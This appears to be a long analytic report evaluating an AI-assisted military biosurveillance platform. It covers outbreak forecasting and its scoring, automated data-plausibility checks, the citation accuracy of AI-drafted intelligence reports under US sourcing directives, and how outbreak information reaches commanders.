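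Using both measures lowers R to just under 1, where small errors in the estimated starting R greatly change the expected number of infections. The combined plan leads to about 60 infections if the true starting R is 1.7, but more than 800 if it is 2.3. The planner should run each option with several starting values of R and might add a third measure as a safety margin.

Delaying a troop movement can increase the risk of spreading the disease. Suppose 200 soldiers are due to fly from this base to another. On the first day there is a 33% chance that at least one of them is infectious. After a week, without other measures, the chance is 80%, and after two weeks it is over 99%. Waiting helps only if the soldiers live apart from everyone else in the meantime, so that any infections among them show up before the flight.

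A response also has to keep troops available for duty while reducing infections. If each infection takes someone off duty for five days, doing nothing would lose about 20,000 days of duty. If each vaccination takes half a day, vaccinating in advance would lose 1,250 days to the shots and 9,000 to the remaining infections. A commander might still reject this plan if those 1,250 days fell just before an operation. Software can calculate the days lost, but the commander has to judge how important the operation is.

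The Pentagon has looked for more detailed models. Military Aerospace's *Researchers ask industry for modeling and simulation of disease outbreak* (2025) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked companies in 2025 about simulations that track the spread of a disease at every scale, from individual people to the whole world, and test ways to stop it. DARPA's *Outreach Newsletter* (2025) confirms that this was a request for information, not an offer of a contract. Such models can represent barracks, flights and age groups separately, but each extra detail needs data, which are scarce early in an outbreak.

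### How to score a forecast

A useful forecast gives a range as well as a best guess. The usual measure of its quality is the weighted interval score (WIS), which rises when the forecast is wrong or its range is wide, so lower scores are better.

Each range has a stated probability of containing the actual number. For an 80% range, the share expected to fall outside, written α, is 0.2. The penalty for one range is:

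penalty = width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the actual number outside the range

The full score combines the penalties for K ranges with the error in the middle estimate, or median:

WIS = [½ × |actual − median| + sum of (α/2 × penalty)] / (K + ½)

Suppose two forecasters both predict 100 hospital admissions. One gives an 80% range of 80 to 120 and the other gives 60 to 150.

| Actual admissions | Score for 80–120 | Score for 60–150 |
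|---|---|---|
| 105 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 130 | 19.3 | 16.0 |

The confident forecaster does better when the number is close to 100 and worse when it falls well outside the narrow range. In the main US comparison of COVID-19 forecasts, each forecast consists of 23 numbers that give a median and 11 ranges (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*).

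The score is in the same units as the forecast, so a score of 26 is good for a large state but poor for a small one. Forecasters therefore often divide one model's score by another's, so that a relative score of 0.89 means an 11% improvement.

Two reference forecasts are especially useful for judging Cyberhill's model. The baseline repeats the most recent value, and the ensemble takes the median of the forecasts that teams submit, as *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes for the COVID-19 comparison. If Cyberhill's model can't beat the baseline, analysts don't need it. Wherever an ensemble exists and is at least as accurate as the model, they could use that instead.

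### The military's 2022–23 forecasts

The military's Integrated Biosurveillance Branch has run its own forecasting challenge every flu season since 2019, modeled on the CDC's. *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* (Bova, McGee and colleagues, 2024) contains the first published results, which cover October 2022 to May 2023. Each week, the branch predicted COVID-19 cases and clinic visits for respiratory illness one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered groups of neighboring bases and medical facilities in the United States, and civilians in counties within 30 miles of them.

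The branch used eight models. Some extended past trends, some used machine learning, and some were statistical models designed for counts. It then averaged their results in three ways, and these averages generally did better than most of the individual models.

The forecasts were least accurate at the peaks, which they usually placed two to six weeks late. For COVID-19 cases among military patients, the best combination of models predicted a peak 44% too high and the worst predicted one 457% too high. The worst combination averaged the three models that had performed best, so accuracy in ordinary weeks did not ensure accuracy at the peak. Forecasts of clinic visits were much better, with peaks between 16% too low and 27% too high in those two combinations.

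Bova and colleagues conclude that several models were accurate early enough for leaders to act, which seems generous. Clinic data arrived at least four days late and the forecasts took more time to prepare, so leaders received them almost a week after the latest data. By then the one-week forecasts were nearly useless. The four-week forecasts left plenty of time to act, but their typical scores were between 10% and 98% worse than those of the one-week forecasts.

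The counts also kept changing after they were first reported. The number of COVID-19 cases reported for a given week could rise by 50% over the following month, and counts of clinic visits could rise or fall by 40%. If Cyberhill's platform could collect and correct these data a few days sooner, it might help leaders more than a better model would.

The branch has continued the challenge with outside companies. In 2024 it also began forecasting tick-borne disease one to three months ahead in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The Armed Forces Health Surveillance Division says its respiratory forecasts for this later period were accurate, but its 2024 annual report gives no scores for them.

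### Recent results for flu and COVID-19

Civilian forecasting has a longer record. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten seasons of the CDC's flu forecasting challenge and found that no type of model was consistently best. The CDC's combined forecast was among the top performers every season. Teams also tended to do better the longer they had taken part, though this link was statistically significant in only four seasons.

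The advantage over a naive forecast varies. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) lists average scores for hospital admissions:

| Disease | Naive forecast | Combined forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 22.3 | 19.6 | 12% |
| COVID-19 | 24.8 | 14.6 | 41% |

A complicated model can do worse than a naive forecast, as one in that study did for flu, with a score of 30.

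Combining models does not always improve much on the best one. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), the CDC's combined COVID-19 forecast was only 1% more accurate than the best single model between April 2020 and November 2021. But using the combined forecast meant that nobody had to guess in April 2020 which model would turn out best.

The CDC published its results for the latest flu season in *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on September 30. An AI model from Google was the best at forecasting hospital admissions, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026).

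Longer outlooks are less reliable. In August 2025, the CDC expected the winter's COVID-19 peak to be similar to the previous one or higher. The actual peak was 2.0 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, less than half the previous peak of 4.2, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. The agency's model predicted the timing much better, to within a week. The CDC also correctly predicted that the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) would be within 20% of the previous winter's. It was 15% lower, which shows that an accurate forecast of the total can hide a large error for one disease.

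Current forecasts still span wide ranges. For the week ending December 12, 2026, the CDC's range for new flu admissions is 10,900 to 41,400, according to Xinhua's *美国本流感季感染病例已超460万例* (2026). Hospitals reported 13,682 in the week ending November 21, so the range runs from a fall of about 20% to a tripling. Hospital planners can use it to decide how much spare capacity to arrange.

### AI systems that build forecasting models

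In Google's system, a language model writes a program to forecast next week's admissions rather than guessing the number itself. The system runs the program on past data and scores it. The model then rewrites the program many times, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. People can also give the model ideas from research papers or ask it to combine two existing methods.

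Aygün and colleagues tested this system on COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. Its average score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast, an 11% improvement based on the unrounded scores. But the researchers ran the test after the season ended, using data that hospitals had since corrected. The teams behind the combined forecast had only the early, error-prone numbers.

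Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, checked how much this mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the last available number later changed:

| Later change in the last number | Google's score relative to the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

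The two forecasts were equally good where the data hardly changed. Google's advantage was largest where it benefited most from corrected data. Bracher and Funk attribute almost all of the 11% to the corrected data. Some of the advantage in the middle rows could be real, but the test can't show how much.

A live test avoids the problem because nobody has the corrected data yet. From November 2025, Google submitted weekly flu forecasts for every US state, up to four weeks ahead, according to Google Research. It also made live forecasts for COVID-19 and RSV. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's combined forecasts for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who had criticized the earlier test, confirm that the combination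 topped all three leaderboards.

This is strong evidence that AI can write forecasting models at least as good as those of expert teams. The phrase "matched or beat" suggests that the lead was sometimes small, and the 11% from the earlier test is not a fair estimate of its size. The result also covers only one season, in a country with years of weekly hospital data.

Other researchers have used AI to make the forecasts themselves. Influpaint adapts image-generation technology to treat a flu season as a picture with the future weeks missing and fill them in. In the CDC's 2023–24 challenge it ranked 24th of 27 models, and its 90% ranges contained the actual number only 72% of the time, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). A year later it ranked first of 36 on the ordinary score but 11th on the relative score. The ordinary score gives more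 weight to large states and busy weeks, so the relative score is more useful to a planner for a small base.

Language models can also use non-numerical information. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* introduces PandemicLLM, which treats forecasting as reasoning about text, so it can use descriptions of public policy. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), language models estimate how much people will mix, and an epidemic model calculates the resulting infections. This method's average score was 1,298, 47% better than using data on people's movements. The estimates of mixing became inaccurate when governments changed their policies after the forecast date. The test also used a past epidemic, so the language models may already have learned what happened from their training text.

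*EpiGuard* (2026) may be the approach closest to an assistant for military analysts. Its language model assesses the evidence, selects from a pool of forecasting models and writes a report. In one case study it predicted a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice, but a single success doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm.

AI can also make modeling very cheap. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that reads the literature, derives and simulates an epidemic model, and writes up the results for about $1.57 per study. At that price, an analyst could order a hundred models of the same outbreak, and the hard part would be deciding which ones to trust.

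### Why forecasts fail

Most short-term models extend the recent trend, so they tend to fail when it changes. An outbreak may peak because few susceptible people remain, because people become more careful, or because the weather changes. Modellers can learn little about any of these from early case counts.

On the base of 5,000, for example, if R is 2 and everyone is susceptible, cases double every 3.5 days and about 4,000 people are eventually infected. If the disease is twice as contagious but half the base is already immune, cases still double every 3.5 days, but only about 2,000 people are infected. Because the early counts are the same in both scenarios, no amount of computing could distinguish them from those counts alone, but blood tests for immunity could.

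The errors don't always go in the same direction, so analysts can't apply a standard correction. The military's 2022–23 forecasts usually predicted peaks that were too high and too late. German forecasts for 2024–25 were often too flat and began to decline too soon. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models predicted severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but they didn't start falling until mid-February.

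New pathogens are harder still to model, because there are no past seasons to learn from and doctors may not know how long patients are infectious. Martinson and colleagues report that Google's system performed well on RSV despite a shortage of data, but RSV was a much easier test than an unknown virus because it returns every year and doctors have studied it for decades. Familiar viruses can change too. The CDC's COVID-19 forecast for 2025–26 was too high, and the agency lists the lack of a new variant that escapes immunity as one possible reason.

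Reporting delays can hide growth. If last week's final count was 150 and this week's first count is also 150, the outbreak looks stable. But if late reports add 50% to this week's count, the real number is 225 and the outbreak is growing fast. Forecasters try to avoid this problem with "nowcasting", which estimates what the latest count will be once all the reports are in. The German teams did this before making their forecasts, and their estimates were good overall, although some were too high after the Christmas break.

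Nowcasting needs a record of past reporting delays, which may not exist for an outbreak that analysts find through a foreign newspaper. The good results for US flu are therefore weak evidence of how well Cyberhill's platform could forecast an unexplained fever in a remote district. For such an outbreak, a few scenarios with stated assumptions would reflect the uncertainty better than a precise curve. The platform should also show commanders which kind of forecast they are looking at.

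### Automatic checks for implausible data

The military's forecasters already use software to catch some bad data and forecasts. PLANES, short for Plausibility Analysis of Epidemiological Signals, compares each new series of numbers with the history of the same place. Nagraj, Benefield and colleagues (2025), in *PLANES*, describe seven checks:

| Check | What triggers a warning |
|---|---|
| Difference | A bigger jump than any before |
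| Cover | A forecast range for the first week that excludes the latest count |
| Taper | A forecast range that narrows further into the future |
| Repeat | The same number more times in a row than ever before |
| Trend | A sharp change in the slope or direction of the curve |
| Shape | A forecast curve unlike any earlier one |
| Zero | A zero in a place that has never reported one |

PLANES adds up the warnings into a score, and users can weight some checks more than others. The difference, repeat and zero checks also work on incoming case counts. A clinic that suddenly reports no fevers, for example, has probably stopped sending data.

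The surveillance division helped to develop PLANES and tested it from winter 2023 to July 2024. During flu season the division's forecasters produce more than 30,000 individual forecasts a week for over 100 locations, too many to check by hand. PLANES only flags problems, and a person still has to look at them, although the division's report credits the tool with eliminating manual review.

That person is essential because a real outbreak can look like bad data. A new disease may cause the biggest jump a clinic has ever recorded and produce an unfamiliar curve. If Cyberhill's platform automatically deleted numbers that failed such checks, it could remove the first evidence of an attack or a pandemic. The platform should keep the original numbers and show the warning beside them. A forecast can also pass all seven checks and still be wrong. For example, a forecast of an ordinary winter looks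 plausible even if the winter turns out to be unusual.

Cyberhill will also have to persuade users who have turned down other tools. In 2024 the division evaluated two outbreak analysis programs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, RED Alert and AIDO, and found they had little potential for its work.

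## Writing intelligence reports that can be traced to their sources

After analysts confirm an outbreak and estimate its course, they write a report for the people who will act on it. Cyberhill Partners promises that AI will draft these reports and save analysts time "while preserving traceability back to source data". The company has not published its method or named the language models it uses, so the steps below describe how such software usually works.

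### From documents to a draft

1. The software searches the collected documents for passages that bear on the question, such as everything about fevers in one district since Monday.
2. A language model receives those passages, with an instruction to write only from them.
3. The model attaches a source to each statement, ideally with the exact words that support it.
4. A second program or model compares each statement with its source and flags any that don't match.
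5. An analyst reads the draft, corrects it and approves it.

Citations in a report have to lead back to the original document. A case count might pass from a foreign article to a translation, then to a record and a report. If the citation stops at the record, a mistranslated number will look well sourced. ServiceNow's audit log would not fix this because it records only changes.

The fourth step works better on single facts than on whole sentences. "Eleven people fell ill after the flood and two died" contains at least three facts, and a source might support only two of them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that splits medical answers into single facts and checks each one against the source documents. The method helped small models more than large ones, which could be useful if the platform has to run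 on a closed military network with limited computing power.

A checker that looks only for support will miss contrary evidence. A newspaper might report an outbreak that the health ministry denies, and a draft that cites only the newspaper would pass every check. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a 2025 research competition, TREC BioGen, that required systems to find documents both supporting and refuting a biomedical claim. Cyberhill could add a search for refuting documents to its fourth step.

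### The rules for US intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their writing standards in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to distinguish between information from sources, assumptions that fill gaps, and judgments, which are the conclusions they draw from the information and assumptions. Analysts must also consider other explanations and tell readers when a judgment has changed since the last report.

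For probabilities, analysts must use a fixed vocabulary:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

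Software could easily check a draft's wording against this table, but a word that fits the table can still mislead. A 33% chance that a group of departing soldiers includes an infectious person counts as "unlikely", and a commander who reads only that word may not realize the risk is one in three. The draft should also give the number.

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can think something is very likely but have low confidence because the judgment rests on one newspaper. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

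ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, requires analysts to cite a source whenever the text refers to it directly or a judgment depends on it. They should cite the most original version available, and a reader who opens it should see at once why it is relevant. If the information is much older than the publication, they must say so. They must keep a copy of any web page that might change, normally for at least a year. In a crisis they can send a report without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

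AI adds more requirements. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it, and must keep outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. A separate ODNI standard for open-source material, signed in December 2024, covers how to cite AI tools, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research's guide to that standard explains that the model version, settings and prompt matter because changing any of them can change the output.

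These rules apply to intelligence agencies, and each agency decides which of its products the sourcing directive covers. The Pentagon's medical intelligence center is part of one of those agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Defense Health Agency is not an intelligence agency, so its surveillance division may not have to follow the directives. The directives are still a good public standard for judging Cyberhill's promise, since the company calls its drafts "intelligence products".

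### A three-sentence draft with two errors

The fictional fever outbreak in Saro can show what a reviewer has to do. Suppose the software writes this draft on June 7, before the laboratory has identified the cause:

| Draft sentence | Cited source | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper reported on June 3 that 11 people with high fevers had gone to the district hospital and that two of them had died. | Newspaper story, June 3 | The same place, symptoms, number of patients and number of deaths |
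| Floodwater has contaminated the town's drinking water. | Government notice, May 31 | A list of flooded streets, with nothing about drinking water |
| The hospital is treating 19 patients. | Health ministry bulletin, June 6 | 19 patients in the hospital on June 4 |

The first citation is sound because the reviewer can open the story and check each fact in the sentence against it. The sentence also attributes the numbers to the newspaper, so it remains true even if the newspaper is wrong.

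The second source is real, recent and about the right flood, so a reviewer who only checks that the link works will approve it. A reviewer will catch the error only by looking for words in the notice that support "contaminated" and finding none. The model presented a plausible guess as a fact. The guess is worth keeping, but the report should label it as a judgment and give the reasons for it.

The error in the third sentence is harder to see, and an automatic checker could easily miss it, because the number matches the source. The reviewer catches it by asking on what date each number was true. The missing date matters a great deal here. If the count rose from 11 on June 3 to 19 on June 7, cases would be doubling about every five days. If it reached 19 on June 4, they would be doubling in little more than one day. Counts this small can't establish a growth rate, but the second pattern is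 a reason to phone the hospital much sooner. Software could prevent many of these errors by rejecting any case count without a date.

After the review, the last two sentences might read: "Flooding has probably contaminated the town's drinking water, although no test has confirmed this. On June 4 the hospital was treating 19 patients, according to a health ministry bulletin of June 6." The analyst could add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in the judgment about the water is low because the only evidence for it is the location of the flood and the type of illness.

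### How often AI-written text outruns its sources

Medical questions are the closest well-studied equivalent to outbreak reports. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above the search results. They used software to compare the statements with the cited pages and corrected the result for the software's errors. The cited page supported only about 57% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 21% made factual claims without a citation. One answer included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not on any of the cited pages.

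The overviews also cited no sources in about 18% of answers to high-risk questions, compared with 6% for low-risk questions. The high-risk questions may have differed in other ways, such as length, but the pattern is a bad sign for military use, where urgent questions most need sources.

Google writes these overviews for the general public, from whatever the web contains. A system with a small set of trusted documents should do better. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, four clinical guidelines and 222 invented questions whose answers were in the guidelines. Each model had to back every claim with an exact quotation. The researchers checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline and supported the whole claim. The last column shows what happened when another model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence.

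| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

In most of the failures, the model added a small detail that was missing from its quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted supported only the aspirin, not the start date. Models also sometimes overstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to too many patients. The second search found much of the missing evidence in documents that the model had already read. Cyberhill could therefore improve its drafts considerably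 with current models by adding such a search.

Even with a 93% success rate per claim, only about 42% of one-page summaries containing 12 claims would have every claim fully supported, assuming the errors are independent. At 78%, the share falls to 5%. An analyst therefore can't safely check only a few of the citations.

The large differences between models also matter because the Pentagon may change models. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic's products a "supply chain risk" and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Anthropic went to court over the decision. If Cyberhill has to replace a model, it should test the citations again.

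Older results were worse in some respects, though the tests are too different to show a trend. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported.

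News in several languages is closer to the platform's material. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which software wrote short English reports from about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. People who could read the articles judged most of the citations. Even for the system with the best-supported text, the cited articles fully supported only 64% of the sentences. An automatic checker scored the same system at 93%.

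The human score may be slightly too low because, through an administrative error, a strict AI model judged about a third of the citations. But the 29-point gap is too large to ignore. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, which fits the automatic scores much better than the human ones. In the Google test, the automatic checker usually erred the other way, rejecting statements that people accepted. If Cyberhill publishes a traceability score, it should explain who or what judged the citations.

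The reports in the news competition also left out most of the important information. Assessors listed an average of 16 key questions for each report, and the best system answered about 23% of them, or fewer than four, with proper support. This was partly because reports were limited to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words. A draft can therefore have a sound source for every sentence and still omit the fact that a commander needs.

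### When the documents don't contain the answer

A model may also guess when it has no source to work from. *Med-V1* (2026) compares how GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions under seven instructions for citing sources. Most of the DOIs (permanent identification numbers for scientific papers) that the models wrote were invalid. GPT-5 was about as bad as GPT-4o at giving citations that led to a real paper. Software can catch an invented DOI by looking it up, but it is harder to catch a real document that doesn't support the claim, like the flood notice in Saro.

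Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the guidelines could answer, and they expect models to do worse when the evidence is missing. Early outbreak reports often lack the patients' ages, the test results and the cause. If a report template has a box for each of these, the model may fill them all anyway, so the template should accept "not reported" as a complete answer. The software should also show analysts how often the model gives that answer. If it almost never does so for one-paragraph news stories, it is probably guessing.

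### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Every safeguard so far ends with an analyst reading the draft. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Google users rarely compare an AI Overview with its sources. Professionals have stronger reasons to check, but they don't always do it systematically. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* draws on interviews with doctors in the United States and the Netherlands. Some described relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer or asking the model further questions, while others looked at the references.

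Gut feeling helps catch strange answers, but it would do little to catch the undated count of 19 patients in Saro, which looks normal. Asking the model again is also weak protection, because it may repeat the mistake with more explanation.

Citations can make this problem worse if they reassure readers who never open them. The study of atomic fact-checking cites a randomized experiment in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when each claim had a link to a guideline. Higher trust alone doesn't show that the links helped clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, and it would be harmful if they also trusted wrong answers more.

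A better model can lead to more finished reports with errors if reviewers trust it too much. Suppose a draft contains three unsupported claims and a careful reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each. About 27% of finished reports will still contain at least one error. If a better model makes only one unsupported claim per draft, but the reviewer trusts it and catches only half of them, 50% of finished reports will contain an error. These figures are invented, but they show why the Pentagon should measure how well the analyst and the software perform together.

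In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems that reward fast, readable work can gradually weaken analysts' understanding, usually without causing an obvious mistake. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but it seems plausible for disease reports, because an analyst who approves a smooth draft may miss a conflict between two case counts that they would have had to notice if they had written the summary themselves.

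### Time saved after checking

Cyberhill has released no figures on how much time its drafting tool saves. The savings depend mostly on how long it takes to check the drafts. Suppose an analyst needs 90 minutes to write a one-page summary by hand, and three of the 12 claims in an AI draft need repair, which is about the rate for the better models in Zhang's test.

| Task | Analyst must search each source | Exact quotation appears beside each claim |
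|---|---|---|
| Request the draft | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Check 12 claims | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Repair three claims | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Total | 53 minutes | 29 minutes |

In this invented example, showing the quotation increases the time saved per report from 37 minutes to 61. This change is probably the cheapest improvement Cyberhill could make.

But the 90 minutes also included reading the source documents. If that took 40 minutes and the analyst still needs to do it to form a judgment, the totals rise to 93 and 69 minutes. The first total is longer than the 90 minutes for writing by hand, though the checks would go somewhat faster after the reading. An analyst who skips the reading saves that time but relies on the software to have found everything important. A fair comparison would therefore time the whole job, including corrections after the report has gone out,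 and count the errors in both versions.

### How far to automate the writing

The argument for automation is that a small team can't read thousands of publications closely, few teams include a reader of every local language, and a report is of little use if it arrives after the troops have moved. Intelligence leaders also want to adopt new technology quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech."

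Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, revealed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report. According to Defense One, he expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's writing standards, without doing the analysts' thinking for them. Editing and comparing drafts with the standards carry little risk. Drafting key judgments is riskier because they require more thinking than any other part of a report. A reviewer can check a fact against a document, but has to work through all the evidence to know whether a judgment is right.

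Juan Ubiera, who runs the military's biosurveillance branch, expected AI to widen what analysts could investigate. Chris Nichols, who manages data systems for the Defense Health Agency, is more cautious. *Chris Nichols Is Bringing a Healthy Skepticism of Emerging Tech to DHA* (Host, 2026) reports his view that the agency should be careful about adding AI before it has fixed the underlying processes and policies. Otherwise, he warned, "you're laying technology on processes that are not resolved".

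Nichols's point about military health care in general also applies well to biosurveillance. The surveillance division covered mpox in six different products in 2024. AI could save analysts a lot of repetitive writing if readers need all six. But if some exist only because nobody has decided to stop producing them, AI would make it easier to keep writing them and leave analysts with six drafts to check.

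The daily early-warning email looks like the best place to start because it consists largely of short factual items. Each item could include its date and an exact quotation, which would make it quick to check. The executive summaries should probably come last because their main value is in the recommendations.

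## Giving commanders one picture

Commanders have to act on reports of disease together with reports on the weather, supplies and the enemy. Cyberhill Partners promises analysts and operational commanders one shared view of biological threats but has not published an example of what commanders would see. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security have built several systems with much the same aim since 2007, and most of the problems outsiders documented had little to do with software.

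### What a commander needs to know

The fictional outbreak in Saro can show what the picture has to contain. On June 7, a day before the laboratory identifies the disease, the screen of the commander at nearby Camp Alder might look like this:

| Question | Entry for Camp Alder, June 7 |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 19 patients in Saro's hospital on June 4; two deaths by June 3; cause of the fevers unknown |
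| How sure are the analysts? | A newspaper and the health ministry both report patients. Contaminated water is a likely cause. Confidence in that judgment is low. |
| Which units and plans does it affect? | 400 troops who drink treated water from the Saro River; a river crossing planned for June 10 |
| What can be done? | Avoid floodwater, test the camp's water, restrict leave, issue an antibiotic or move the exercise; laboratory result due June 8 |

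Disease analysts can fill in the first two rows. The third needs the exercise plan, which the commander's operations staff keep, and the fourth depends on what medicine the camp has in stock. A system that only tracks outbreaks would leave the staff to work out the last two rows themselves.

Suppose 20 soldiers will each be ill for 14 days if the disease has reached the camp, a loss of 280 days of duty. The next table uses invented numbers to compare three responses, each on its own. To find how likely it must be that the disease has reached the camp for a response to be worth doing, divide the days of duty the response would use up by the days it would save if the disease is there.

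| Response | Days of duty it costs | Days it saves if the threat is real | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep troops out of floodwater | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Issue a preventive antibiotic | 16 | 250 | 6% |
| Move the exercise | 2,000 | 280 | Never |

Even a threat to the camp that an analyst calls "very unlikely", meaning 5–20%, is therefore usually a good reason for the commander to issue the antibiotic. Moving the exercise would lose more duty days than it saved even if the threat were certain. If a worse disease put 120 soldiers out of action for 30 days each, moving would be worthwhile above a probability of about 56%. Counting deaths as well as duty days would lower all of these thresholds.

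Restricting leave helps mainly against diseases that spread from person to person. Leptospirosis, the cause in this example, rarely does, so a leave ban would do little except keep soldiers off flooded streets. But nobody knows the cause on June 7. A one-evening ban disrupts little and is easy to lift, whereas moving the exercise is hard to reverse. The commander could impose the ban, wait a day for the laboratory result and then decide on the other measures, but only if the screen shows when the result is due.

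Colonel Dennison Segui, who commands an Army field laboratory, argued that commanders who know which threats are present have more freedom because they don't have to guard against the others (*DHA-GEIS strengthens biosurveillance, force health protection during African Lion 26*, an article from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service). Laboratory results can also guide smaller decisions. During another 2026 exercise, portable laboratories gave their results directly to medical planners, and a National Guard physician assistant said the unit was watching its soldiers for symptoms of the conditions the laboratories had found (DVIDS's *Innovation, biosurveillance enhance force health protection during Justified Accord 2026*).

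### Why the information is hard to combine

The full picture would often have to be on a classified network. The fever in Saro is public news, but the date of the river crossing and the number of soldiers too sick to fight may be secret. Information can move fairly easily from an unclassified network up to a secret one, but moving it down requires a review, in case secrets go with it. Local doctors, most allied medical staff and many contractors can't use the secret network, although they may know the most about the outbreak.

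Keeping a copy on each network creates a different problem, because the copies can differ. If an analyst corrects a case count from 13 to 11 on the unclassified copy, the correction has to reach the secret copy before the commander reads that copy. Intelligence about the outbreak may also appear only on the secret copy, so people working on the unclassified one won't know that their assessment is out of date.

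Someone also has to persuade the owners of the data to share it. Health agencies, the military services and foreign governments collect data under their own laws and under promises to patients. *The Global Biosurveillance Portal* (Anderson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers of an earlier military system listed the data users needed and identified possible providers for each item. They then had to work out with each provider how to bring the data in, with a formal agreement where necessary. An ally may also set conditions, such as a ban on passing its figures to a third country.

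Even shared data may be hard to combine. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program maintains a dictionary of terms and standard file structures so that its systems can exchange records. It planned to spend $459,000 on this in fiscal 2020, according to its budget document *Chemical/Biological Defense (Op Sys Dev)* (2019). Standard files let one system read another's case counts, but the counts still aren't comparable if one country includes suspected cases and its neighbor reports only confirmed ones.

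The picture then has to reach the systems that commanders already use, which the Pentagon is trying to link through CJADC2. The connection could be as simple as a dated record that puts a symbol on the commander's map. But map symbols don't suit outbreaks very well, because an outbreak has no clear edge and the latest case count may be a week old. A circle around Saro would look as precise as a circle showing the range of an enemy gun. The symbol should therefore show the date of the data and how sure the analysts are, even if this clutters the map.

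### RAND's 2013 assessment

The White House budget office asked the Pentagon for a full review of its biosurveillance, and RAND, a nonprofit research organization, did the analysis. *Toward Integrated DoD Biosurveillance* (2013) ranked force health protection as the most important mission, followed by defense against biological weapons and then global health security.

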